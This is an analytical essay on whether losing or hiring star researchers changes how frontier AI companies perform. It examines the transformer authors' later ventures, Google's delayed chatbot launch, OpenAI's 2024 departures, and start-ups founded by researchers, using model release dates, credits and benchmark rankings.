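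This benefit comes early and doesn't last. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, its budget is 16 times larger after two years, and a recipe tuned for the old budget may no longer be the best one. Analysts who moved between equal banks also took two years to recover their earlier performance. A newly hired researcher's knowledge could therefore be most useful in the first months and out of date by the time the researcher is fully productive.

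How much a person's performance drops after changing employers probably depends on the job. *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, makes this point using research on American football. In AI, an engineer who keeps training runs going works with software that the company built for its own chips and would have to learn another system after a move, while someone who invents optimisers like Muon could do the same work almost anywhere.

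Team capital may also lose value when the field changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examined AI researchers before and after deep learning took over the field around 2013. Teams with older collaborations published less and had less influence. After 2013, researchers who kept to their earlier topics or methods published more papers, but those papers were less influential. These are associations, and weaker researchers may have been slower to change for other reasons. Still, a company that loses part of a long-standing team just before a major change in methods may lose less than it fears.

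A researcher's move to a rival ends joint work with former colleagues, as the deaths in these studies did, but in one respect it is worse for the old company, because a competitor gains the researcher. The field as a whole keeps the researcher's skill but loses some team capital.

### Direct evidence on AI researchers

There is little evidence on how AI researchers perform after changing employers. The largest recent study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses about 535 million employment records from 2010 to 2022. In 2022, the 10 per cent of companies that hired the most AI staff from other companies made 73 per cent of all such hires, up from 56 per cent in 2010. Companies more central to the network of these moves had a higher market value a year later, by about 2.3 per cent for each standard deviation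 of centrality, after accounting for the size of their AI workforce.

Li and colleagues did not measure what any of the people they studied produced. They identified AI jobs by keywords, so the ten US companies they rank as most central include Walmart and General Motors. Their data also end in 2022, before most of the bidding for frontier researchers.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) found that faculty who changed university kept publishing at about the rate their earlier trend predicted. Even moves to more prestigious universities brought no lasting gain, and four years after a move the citation impact of their work was about 11 per cent below trend. These effects are milder than the fall among analysts, perhaps because professors can often keep their coauthors when they move, whereas a researcher who joins a rival AI company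 usually can't.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) looks directly at frontier companies and argues that they lose significant operational understanding through constant turnover among senior staff. It describes who left and where they went, but does not measure their work before and after they moved. Repeating the analyst study would require a yearly score for each researcher, and frontier companies keep much of the relevant work secret.

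## The transformer authors and Google's late chatbot

Without such scores, the careers of particular researchers have to serve as evidence. Eight people at Google invented the transformer in 2017. They have since founded seven companies between them, none of which has built a frontier model. OpenAI, rather than Google, used the transformer to release the first chatbot that hundreds of millions of people adopted.

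Earlier language networks, such as the LSTM, read text one word at a time, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps that chips can't run in parallel. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues compared all the words with one another at once. Their model computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a word's query by every word's key to score how relevant each one is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

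attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole passage, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Chips can calculate the scores for all million pairs of words in a 1,000-word passage at the same time, so developers could train much larger models in a reasonable time.

"Attention Is All You Need" lists its eight authors as equal contributors, and a note explains who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the word-by-word design with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed the attention formula. The idea also needed a good deal of engineering. Niki Parmar tested many variants, and Llion Jones wrote the first version of the code. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, then an intern, replaced that code with software that greatly improved the results.

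### What the authors did next

| Company and transformer authors | Aim | Outcome | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (Polosukhin, 2017) | Software that writes code, then a blockchain | Runs the blockchain | No, not its business |
| Cohere (Gomez, 2019) | Language models for businesses | Sells its own models; valued at $6.8 billion in 2025 | No, prefers smaller and cheaper models |
| Inceptive (Uszkoreit, 2021) | Designing RNA medicines with AI | Works on drug design | Never tried |
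| Character.AI (Shazeer, 2021) | Chatbots that play characters | Google hired its founders in 2024 | No, but trained its own large models |
| Adept (Vaswani and Parmar, 2022) | AI agents that operate software | Both left within about a year; Amazon hired most of the staff in 2024 | No, but planned general-purpose models |
| Essential AI (Vaswani and Parmar, 2023) | Business automation, later open research | Published small open-weight models | No |
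| Sakana AI (Jones, 2023) | Methods inspired by nature, such as combining existing models | Valued at about $2.6 billion in 2025 | Chose not to compete on size |
| OpenAI (Kaiser joined in 2021, Shazeer in 2026) | General-purpose AI | Released ChatGPT in 2022 | Yes |

The founders of Inceptive, Near and Sakana AI did not set out to build a frontier model, so their companies are weak evidence about whether star researchers can build one. Character.AI and Adept are better tests, and both ran short of money for compute. Character.AI raised $150 million in March 2023, two months after Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI that the press put at $10 billion. When Adept's leaders joined Amazon in 2024, the company said its original plan would have required constant fundraising to pay for its models. Character.AI gave up training large models the same year, after Google hired its founders,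 and its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that the cost was too high even for a very large start-up.

Founders have an interest in blaming a lack of money rather than their own work. But the sums involved make the explanation believable, and Kaiser's career supports it. He joined a company that already had compute and a large team, and went on to work on its reasoning models.

### Why Google did not release a chatbot first

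Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT, and it was not short of researchers or chips. In January 2020, Daniel De Freitas and other Google researchers published a paper on Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Human judges rated 79 per cent of its replies as sensible and specific, compared with 86 per cent for people and 56 per cent for the best rival chatbot. Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters and took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, slightly more than GPT-3. In April 2022, Google described PaLM, a larger model trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

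The best-supported explanation for the delay is that Google feared a chatbot's mistakes could harm its reputation. When it published Meena, it withheld a public demonstration, citing problems with safety and bias. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company faced more reputational risk than a start-up and had to be more careful, according to CNBC. Shazeer, who had left over the delay, complained that brand risk kept large companies from launching anything fun. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that the company had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things, and that it had also invested too little in scaling up the transformer. These people's agreement that Google was cautious is more convincing because they disagreed about whether the caution was wise.

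The fear had some basis. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's first public chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Google's approval process turned this caution into delay. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had repeatedly turned down requests from Shazeer and De Freitas to release their chatbot, at least once because it fell short of the company's safety and fairness standards. Internal slides seen by the New York Times in January 2023 described a "green lane" for faster reviews, so Google's managers evidently thought the normal reviews took too long. 虎嗅网's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that Shazeer met similar delays after he returned in 2024, because his proposals needed months of review by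 safety, legal, search and cloud teams. The article gives no source, so it is much weaker evidence than the slides.

Another theory is that Google was protecting its search business. Advertising brings in nearly 80 per cent of Alphabet's revenue, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told the New York Times in 2022 that people who got a perfect answer would have no reason to click on advertisements. This is plausible, but the motive is inferred from Google's source of revenue. Dean instead told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google judged chatbots as it would a search engine and saw that they often got facts wrong. He said it paid too little attention to how useful they were for things nobody would ask a search engine.

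Google also had two laboratories working on language models. Google Brain built LaMDA and PaLM in California, while DeepMind in London built its own large models and a chatbot, Sparrow, that it didn't release either. Dean has recalled writing a one-page memo criticising the company for splitting its people, ideas and compute between them. The split helps explain why Google's models weren't better, but not why the company didn't release its chatbots.

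It is also uncertain how good those chatbots were. When Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, it ran on a small version of LaMDA, and many reviewers found it worse than ChatGPT. Google replaced the model within two months. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that before ChatGPT appeared, Google had been perhaps a few months from releasing its own chatbot, which still had many problems. If he was right, caution delayed Google by months rather than years. Either way, the delay affected which company had the most popular product much more than it affected what the best models could do.

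### How Google caught up

Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and put both groups to work on one family of models, Gemini. Jones, the last transformer author still at the company, left that summer. Google announced Gemini in December and released the largest version, Ultra, in February 2024, 11 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In Google's own tests, Ultra did slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

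Google therefore reached roughly the level of the best public model with none of the eight authors on its staff. It still had Dean, Hassabis and hundreds of other experienced researchers, and more of its own AI chips than almost anyone. A company with those resources could replace the eight, at least well enough to catch up.

Google's managers seem to have thought that Shazeer was worth having anyway. In August 2024, they made a licence-and-hire deal with Character.AI, paying about $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and hiring its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, along with about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. Much of the money went to Character.AI's investors in exchange for their shares, so the price wasn't for Shazeer alone. Even so, investors had last valued the entire company at only $1 billion.

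According to 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*, Shazeer became one of Gemini's three technical leaders, alongside Dean and Oriol Vinyals, and led pretraining for a new generation of models. Fifteen months after the deal, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) describes as briefly leading the industry. But 钛媒体 wrote that Gemini had narrowed the gap under Shazeer without ever leading in any area. Google's spending on chips also rose steeply during those 15 months, so any lead may not have been Shazeer's doing.

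### The departures of 2026

Google fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic again in the first half of 2026, before Gemini's three leaders left. OpenAI told its staff on 17 June that Shazeer was joining, and made him head of research on model architecture. Sam Altman wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Two days later, John Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic after almost nine years at DeepMind. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so his departure probably matters less for Gemini than Shazeer's.

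Dean left Google on 5 August after 27 years. Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, his programming partner of nearly three decades, left with him to found Discovery Loop. The company aims to build AI that can propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results by itself. Pichai had tried hard to keep them. Vinyals told Wired that any fundamental change in a big company means overcoming a lot of inertia, according to 量子位's *突发，Jeff Dean离职创业！谷歌股价应声蒸发1.34万亿* (2026).

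Studies of analysts and inventors suggest that people who move as a group keep more of their performance, and few groups have worked together for as long as this one. Google hasn't lost their work completely. It invested in Discovery Loop and will supply cloud services and some early computing power. 新质动能's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) reports that the two companies will also collaborate on research. Shazeer's move is a clearer loss, because a direct competitor gained what he knows.

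Alphabet's shares fell 4 per cent on the day Dean left, cutting the company's value by about $180 billion. The fall does not show how much investors valued four researchers, because Google announced at the same time that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over. Kavukcuoglu was already leading development of the next model, Gemini 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), so the person in charge of Google's most important project stayed.

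### What Gemini 4's results show so far

That same month, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of becoming one again. Members of the Gemini team stuck the report to their desks. About two months after it appeared, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, scored 53 on the firm's index of overall ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. By 18 November, Google had released three more versions. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that the last, Neon, scored 61 and came third, behind the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

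The order of events at Google is misleading because research takes so long to reach a product. Google slipped while Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals were there and recovered after they left, which appears to contradict the lead reading. But Kavukcuoglu said in November that his team had chosen the research directions now producing results six or seven months earlier, around April or May, before any of the three had left. He also said that each generation of Gemini rests on at least a year of work. The three were therefore at Google for much of the research behind Gemini 4, as they had been for the weaker models before it. On this timetable, a generation of Gemini developed entirely without them could not appear before August 2027.

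Artificial Analysis found that Argon was far better than its predecessor at carrying out long tasks and at indicating when it lacked an answer. However, it answered 50 per cent of factual questions correctly, five points less than its predecessor. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, so these results suggest that much of the improvement came from post-training. If so, Shazeer's specialities, pretraining and architecture, were not the main source of the gain. Argon also generated more than twice as much text per task as GPT-6 Astra to reach the same score, so part of the improvement came from using more compute to answer.

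Google's own explanation was compute and organisation. The compute part is plausible, since The News International reports that Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. But a company that has just lost its best-known researchers has good reason to credit what it still owns. The same motive could explain Kavukcuoglu's later emphasis on AI that helps build its successors. He told an interviewer that AI agents now control part of the computing power used for Gemini research and run experiments on their own. Yet Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), had found no overall speed-up.

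Kavukcuoglu's remarks are also relevant to how long Shazeer's knowledge will be useful to OpenAI. Google's models in November had a different architecture from those of six months earlier, so some of what he knew in June was already out of date. But other teams work on the next two generations while one is still in development. If Shazeer knew their plans, that knowledge could stay useful for longer than any knowledge of how to build a finished model.

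### How the three readings fare

The history of the transformer counts most clearly against the strong claim that the company with the best researchers ends up ahead. In 2017, Google had all eight transformer authors and plenty of compute, but OpenAI still overtook it. Management, willingness to release an imperfect product and the decision to bet on scale also mattered. Research talent was not enough at Character.AI and Adept either, where founders with outstanding records lacked the money to carry out their plans.

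That doesn't make research talent unnecessary. No company in the table reached the frontier without highly skilled researchers, and OpenAI, which did reach it, had strong people of its own. Alec Radford and colleagues built the first GPT on the transformer within a year of its publication, and it took judgement to see how much the design would gain from scale. A fair test would need a company with Google's compute and an ordinary research staff, which Google has never had.

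The claim that leading researchers are hard to replace fits large companies poorly, since Google caught up with GPT-4 after the last of the eight transformer authors had left. It fits small companies better, since Character.AI stopped training large models after Shazeer and about a quarter of its staff left, though the cost of training might have forced the same decision later.

How much the transformer's inventors affected the pace of AI progress depends on how close anyone else was in 2017. Researchers in Montreal had added attention to a word-by-word network in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that used attention and also processed all the words in parallel. The transformer beat it with a fraction of the compute. Since others were working on the same problem, somebody would probably have found a design that trained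 well in parallel. The record can't show whether that design would have scaled as well, or whether it would have arrived a year later or five. Inventions of this size may still depend on people. The mathematician Hannah Fry asked Kavukcuoglu whether AI systems could make a leap like the one to the transformer, instead of refining what already exists. He thought it was possible but had not yet seen it happen.

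## What changed at OpenAI when senior researchers left

The transformer's inventors left Google one or two at a time over six years. OpenAI lost more than two dozen key executives, researchers and long-serving employees in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. If the replacement reading is right that no company can replace such people within a year or two, the departures should have hurt OpenAI's models in 2025.

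### Who left and what they had worked on

OpenAI publishes credits for many of its models, and these show what a person worked on better than a job title does. The roles below come mainly from the credits in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and OpenAI's list of contributors to o1. Most of the dates for 2024 come from Maginative and ABC News' *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*. Fortune named the four people Meta hired in June 2025.

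| Left | Researcher | Documented role | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2020 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan and others | Amodei was vice president of research; Brown and Mann were the first two listed authors of the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan the fifth | Founded Anthropic |
| February 2024 | Andrej Karpathy | Core contributor to GPT-4o | Own start-up |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist; foundational contributor to o1 | Safe Superintelligence |
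| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Alignment co-lead for GPT-4 | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | Led reinforcement learning and alignment for GPT-4; joint head of post-training for GPT-4o | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Thinking Machines |
| September 2024 | Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | Took a break |
| September 2024 | Barret Zoph | Overall training lead in GPT-4's post-training; joint head of post-training for GPT-4o | Thinking Machines |
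| December 2024 | Alec Radford | Led the original GPT models; core contributor to GPT-4o | Independent research |
| June 2025 | Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi | Zhao and Ren were foundational contributors to o1; Yu led the Perception team | Meta |

The best-known people did not always run the projects. In GPT-4's credits, Sutskever, McGrew and Murati appear only under "additional contributions". Jakub Pachocki was the overall lead for pretraining, and Nick Ryder led work on architecture and data. Both stayed through 2024. But credits can understate a senior person's influence, because they don't show who persuaded the company to attempt a model.

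OpenAI also lost people whom the news coverage barely mentioned, including three of the four who led optimisation and architecture on GPT-4o's pretraining team. Daniel Levy left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever, and Sam Schoenholz and Lia Guy later joined Thinking Machines.

### Whether releases slowed and the lead shrank

| Model | Release | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|
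| GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | November 2022 | No other company offered the public a comparable chatbot |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Clearly first; Google took 11 months to match it |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | At or near the top; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on many tests within six weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | First reasoning model |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | OpenAI's largest model, but weaker than reasoning models at mathematics and coding |
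| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI claimed the best results in several fields; rivals had overtaken it by November |

The departure of Anthropic's founders was probably OpenAI's largest early loss of pretraining experience. OpenAI took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The second gap was longer partly because OpenAI had to wait for machines large enough to train GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. Ryder, the third listed author of the GPT-3 paper, stayed and helped lead the work on GPT-4, as did Pachocki. GPT-4 gave OpenAI the longest lead in the table, so the company evidently replaced the people it had lost. Nobody can know whether GPT-4 would have arrived sooner if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

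OpenAI did not release models less often after the departures of 2024. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, slightly less than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and OpenAI released three other major models between them. But version numbers are a poor measure of progress. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives decide largely on gut feeling whether a model deserves the name GPT-5.

OpenAI had lost most of its lead before Sutskever left. Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had roughly matched GPT-4 by March 2024. The departures of that year can't explain this, but the earlier one may partly explain it, since former OpenAI staff built Claude 3 Opus. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI claimed that its new model was the state of the art in coding, mathematics, writing and health. By late November, Patel, Xie and Nishball considered Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3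 the two best models in the world (*TPUv7*, 2025). If the departures of 2024 weakened OpenAI, the effect on its standing took about a year to appear.

### The difficulties with GPT-4.5

The strongest evidence for such an effect comes from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI developed under the name Orion. Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, reported several disappointing training runs that cost about half a billion dollars each. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman eventually announced that Orion would become GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5 and would be OpenAI's last model without built-in reasoning.

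OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". It had the top score in Mertens and colleagues' comparison, which left out reasoning models. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o and had not decided whether to keep offering it to them. Nine months after the release, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. That claim depends on the qualifier "broadly deployed", because OpenAI did finish GPT-4.5 but found it very expensive to run.

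The people in charge of GPT-4.5 were experienced. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino said he had led the machine-learning side of its pretraining, and Amin Tootoonchian described the work on its computing systems. Both had been core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining. They had started on GPT-4.5 about two years before its release, when everyone who left in 2024 was still at OpenAI. Of the people in the table for 2024, only Karpathy, Sutskever and Leike had left by the date Microsoft had expected the model. Radford announced his departure after the disappointing runs, so it can't have caused the original delay.

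A shortage of data may explain more. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the public internet didn't contain enough varied, high-quality text, and the company began paying people to write new material. The Wall Street Journal calculated that a thousand people, each writing 5,000 words a day, would need months to produce a billion tokens, the word fragments that models train on. That is less than 0.01 per cent of the 13 trillion tokens that outsiders think GPT-4 used.

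OpenAI's rivals were also struggling. Futurism, citing Bloomberg, reported in late 2024 that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations and that nobody knew when Anthropic would release Claude 3.5 Opus. Google had just rehired Noam Shazeer, and Anthropic had just gained Schulman and Leike, so the similar trouble at all three companies suggests a common cause other than the loss of senior researchers. Hardware may have been part of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes former OpenAI researcher Rohan Pandey, who argued that companies needed time to build data centres able to supply 100 times GPT-4's compute.

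Later events are more consistent with the departures having slowed OpenAI. By November 2025, Google and Anthropic had each released a very strong new model, while OpenAI, according to Patel and colleagues, still had no successor to GPT-4o's pretraining. Losing three of GPT-4o's four optimisation and architecture leads could have contributed, but so could Google's large supply of its own chips or OpenAI's decision to focus on reasoning models instead.

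### Who built o1

That decision produced o1, which is the best evidence that OpenAI could do without the people who left. Jerry Tworek led the project overall, and he and the other six people in its research leadership, including Pachocki, Mark Chen and Łukasz Kaiser, were still at the company when o1-preview came out. Of the six best-known people who left in 2024, only Sutskever is among the 21 foundational contributors listed in o1's credits. The credits list McGrew, Murati and Zoph as executives and don't include Schulman or Radford.

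Those who left may have done more for o1 than the credits suggest. Coinlive, a minor news site, relayed a post in which Altman thanked Sutskever and McGrew, along with Pachocki and Chen, for their leadership. The timing also limits what we can conclude from o1. OpenAI released the preview four months after Sutskever left, and Murati, McGrew and Zoph, who were there for nearly all of the work, announced their departures about two weeks after the release.

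OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, is a slightly better test. OpenAI announced it in December 2024 with a score of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2 per cent. Much of this work also began before the autumn, but the departure of several research leaders didn't stop it.

OpenAI's strengths and weaknesses in 2025 also do not match its most visible losses. Both heads of GPT-4o's post-training organisation left in 2024, yet OpenAI then made its fastest progress in reasoning, which developers add largely in post-training. It had more trouble with pretraining, even though Ryder, the head of its pretraining organisation, had stayed. The departures are unlikely to be the main reason for the pretraining difficulties, unless the less famous optimisation and architecture leads mattered more than the heads of whole organisations.

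### Other explanations for what followed

OpenAI filled several of the vacancies from within. On the day it announced Sutskever's departure, OpenAI (2024) named Pachocki chief scientist. He had worked there since 2017 and had directed the development of GPT-4. Chen, who had been at the company since 2018, became chief research officer in March 2025, according to NeuronFeed's *Mark Chen*. The Information published two guides in 2024 to the researchers replacing those who had left. OpenAI's later results therefore reflect both the loss of senior people and the promotion of experienced deputies. A company with fewer strong deputies might have suffered much more, and OpenAI can't keep promoting its own without weakening the teams they come from.

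Internal conflict may also have both slowed research and driven people out. Sutskever was a key player in Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024). *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Leike left within hours of Sutskever. Fortune (2024) linked many of the 2024 departures, explicitly or probably, to OpenAI's changing stance on safety. If researchers left in protest because OpenAI had moved people and chips from long-term research to products, that shift could have affected its models even if everyone had stayed.

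People also choose when to leave. Data Center Dynamics reported that, according to Altman, Murati wanted to go while OpenAI was doing well. When people leave at a high point, the following year is likely to look worse even if their departure has no effect. This may have happened with the Wall Street analysts who changed banks at the peak of their reputations.

The senior departures were also part of a wider turnover. According to figures from the investment firm SignalFire, reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI had kept 67 per cent of the employees it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic. OpenAI's engineers were also eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. A decline at OpenAI could therefore have come from the loss of many ordinary engineers, who don't appear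 on a list of famous researchers. Rapid hiring and growing compute would have offset some of the losses and could have hidden the harm they did.

### OpenAI in 2026

Some of the researchers who left have since returned, which provides a partial test of whether regaining them helps OpenAI. Zoph, Schoenholz and Luke Metz, one of GPT-4o's two post-training leads, left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Zoph had been away for less than 16 months. Lilian Weng, who had led applied research for GPT-4's release, followed in July to work on AI that helps to build better AI, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis described the frontier as increasingly a two-horse race between OpenAI and Anthropic. One would expect this if the returning researchers helped, but OpenAI's compute was also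 growing quickly, and the company lost Tworek, the leader of o1, early in the year and gained Shazeer in June.

In November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Early users were less impressed, according to 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026). The developer Theo Browne had Astra spend seven days trying to speed up a compiler, which ended up 56 per cent slower. The article treats such complaints and the departures of two researchers as parts of one crisis. But one of the two, the physicist Xi Yin, had been at OpenAI for only about five months and announced his exit two weeks before Astra's release, much too late for his departure to have had a large effect on the model.

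凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's staff grew from 4,500 in March to about 8,000 in October. Most of the new employees work in sales, delivery and services for business customers, so total headcount is a poor measure of whether OpenAI has replaced its researchers.

### What a credible estimate would need

OpenAI released six main models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect of the departures on efficiency. Even within one company, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. With that much variation, and assuming efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an analyst would need about 70 models from before the departures and 70 from after them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of efficiency. Detecting a 20 per cent loss would take more than 650 on each side. Frontier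 models probably vary less, but even with a fourfold gap, detecting a halving would take about ten on each side.

OpenAI could get much closer to an answer with its internal records, because it trains many small models that it never releases. For each team, it could measure every few months how much compute a standard model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It could then compare teams that lost their leaders with teams that didn't, after accounting for changes in staff, chips and priorities. Departures for reasons unrelated to the work, such as illness or a family move, would be the most useful for this comparison.

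Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would mix two effects, since Schulman's move may have weakened one company and strengthened the other. The combined effect matters for the lead reading, but the replacement reading concerns only the loss to OpenAI. Google DeepMind's contracts could help separate these effects. Some of its researchers must reportedly wait six to 12 months before joining a rival, on full pay but with no active work (Nolan). During that time, Google DeepMind has lost the researcher but no competitor has gained them, so any slowdown in the researcher's old team would reflect the loss alone.

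## Companies founded by star researchers

Companies founded by well-known researchers who left OpenAI or Google offer another test of the scarcity claim. If building a frontier model mainly requires a small elite team, these companies should reach the frontier soon after they can pay for computing power. The best known are Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

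### What counts as reaching the frontier

Companies advertise the benchmarks on which their models do best, so a fair comparison needs one rule for all of them. Here, a company passes if it releases a general-purpose model that comes within 20 points of the best rival on Chatbot Arena within about a month. On this public website, later renamed LMArena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model that is d points behind wins a vote with this probability:

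chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A model 20 points behind wins 47 per cent of votes, one 50 points behind wins 43 per cent, and one 100 points behind wins 36 per cent. Voters reward a pleasant style as well as ability, and companies can tune their models to please them, so a pass is more convincing when another independent test gives the same result.

The table lists each company's first model to pass or, if none passed, its best-known attempt. The money and staff figures are from roughly the date of that model, except for Safe Superintelligence's, which are from the summer of 2026.

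| Company | Founders' background | Model and time since founding | Money raised | Compute | Staff | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | Led work on GPT-3 at OpenAI | Claude 3 Opus, just over 3 years: passed | Over $7bn, some of it only pledged | Rented, amount undisclosed | About 300 | First |
| xAI (2023) | Elon Musk and 11 others, many from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Grok 3, 23 months: passed | About $12bn | Its own cluster of at least 100,000 H100 chips | No reliable figure | Behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
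| Mistral (2023) | Researchers from DeepMind and Meta | Mistral Large, 10 months: failed | About $0.5bn | Rented; training cost under $22m | A few dozen | Behind the frontier |
| Inflection (2022) | A co-founder and a leading researcher of DeepMind, and a co-founder of LinkedIn | Inflection-2.5, 2 years: no independent score | About $1.5bn | Thousands of H100 chips | About 70 | No longer competes |
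| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI's former chief scientist, an OpenAI researcher and an investor | None | Over $7bn | Google chips, with Nvidia's to follow | Over 50 | No confirmed release |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | OpenAI's former technology chief and several of its senior researchers | Inkling, 17 months: failed | At least $2bn | About 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining | No reliable figure | Behind the frontier |

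Under a looser limit of 50 points, Anthropic would pass a year earlier, with its first Claude model, and xAI six months earlier, with Grok-2. Mistral Large would still fail, because it was nearly 100 points behind.

### How large Anthropic was when it got there

Anthropic's founders had unusually relevant experience from GPT-3 and from OpenAI's research on how performance grows with scale. But not all of them were star researchers. Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, according to the investment blog inter.capital.

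Pasricha writes in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. It released the first Claude that March, and in May the model trailed GPT-4 by 50 points and then 30 in two of Chatbot Arena's earliest rankings. So about a hundred people had come close to matching the best model in the world. OpenAI wasn't large either, with 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4.

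Anthropic had 300 employees by the end of that year and released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Within a month the model took first place on Chatbot Arena, though its lead over GPT-4 Turbo was too small to mean much. Cohere, which the transformer co-author Aidan Gomez helped found, was almost the same size, with 275 people. Pasricha gives Cohere's total funding as $435 million and Anthropic's as more than $7 billion. This sixteenfold difference may explain why Cohere stayed behind, but so may its preference for cheaper models for businesses.

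Anthropic was no longer a small team by the time it had a clear lead in 2026. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, from a minor website, puts the company's staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026, almost 60 times the number at the start of 2023. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, much of it to serve customers. He counts $630 billion in contracts for future capacity, 70 per cent of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the contract total at about $800 billion.

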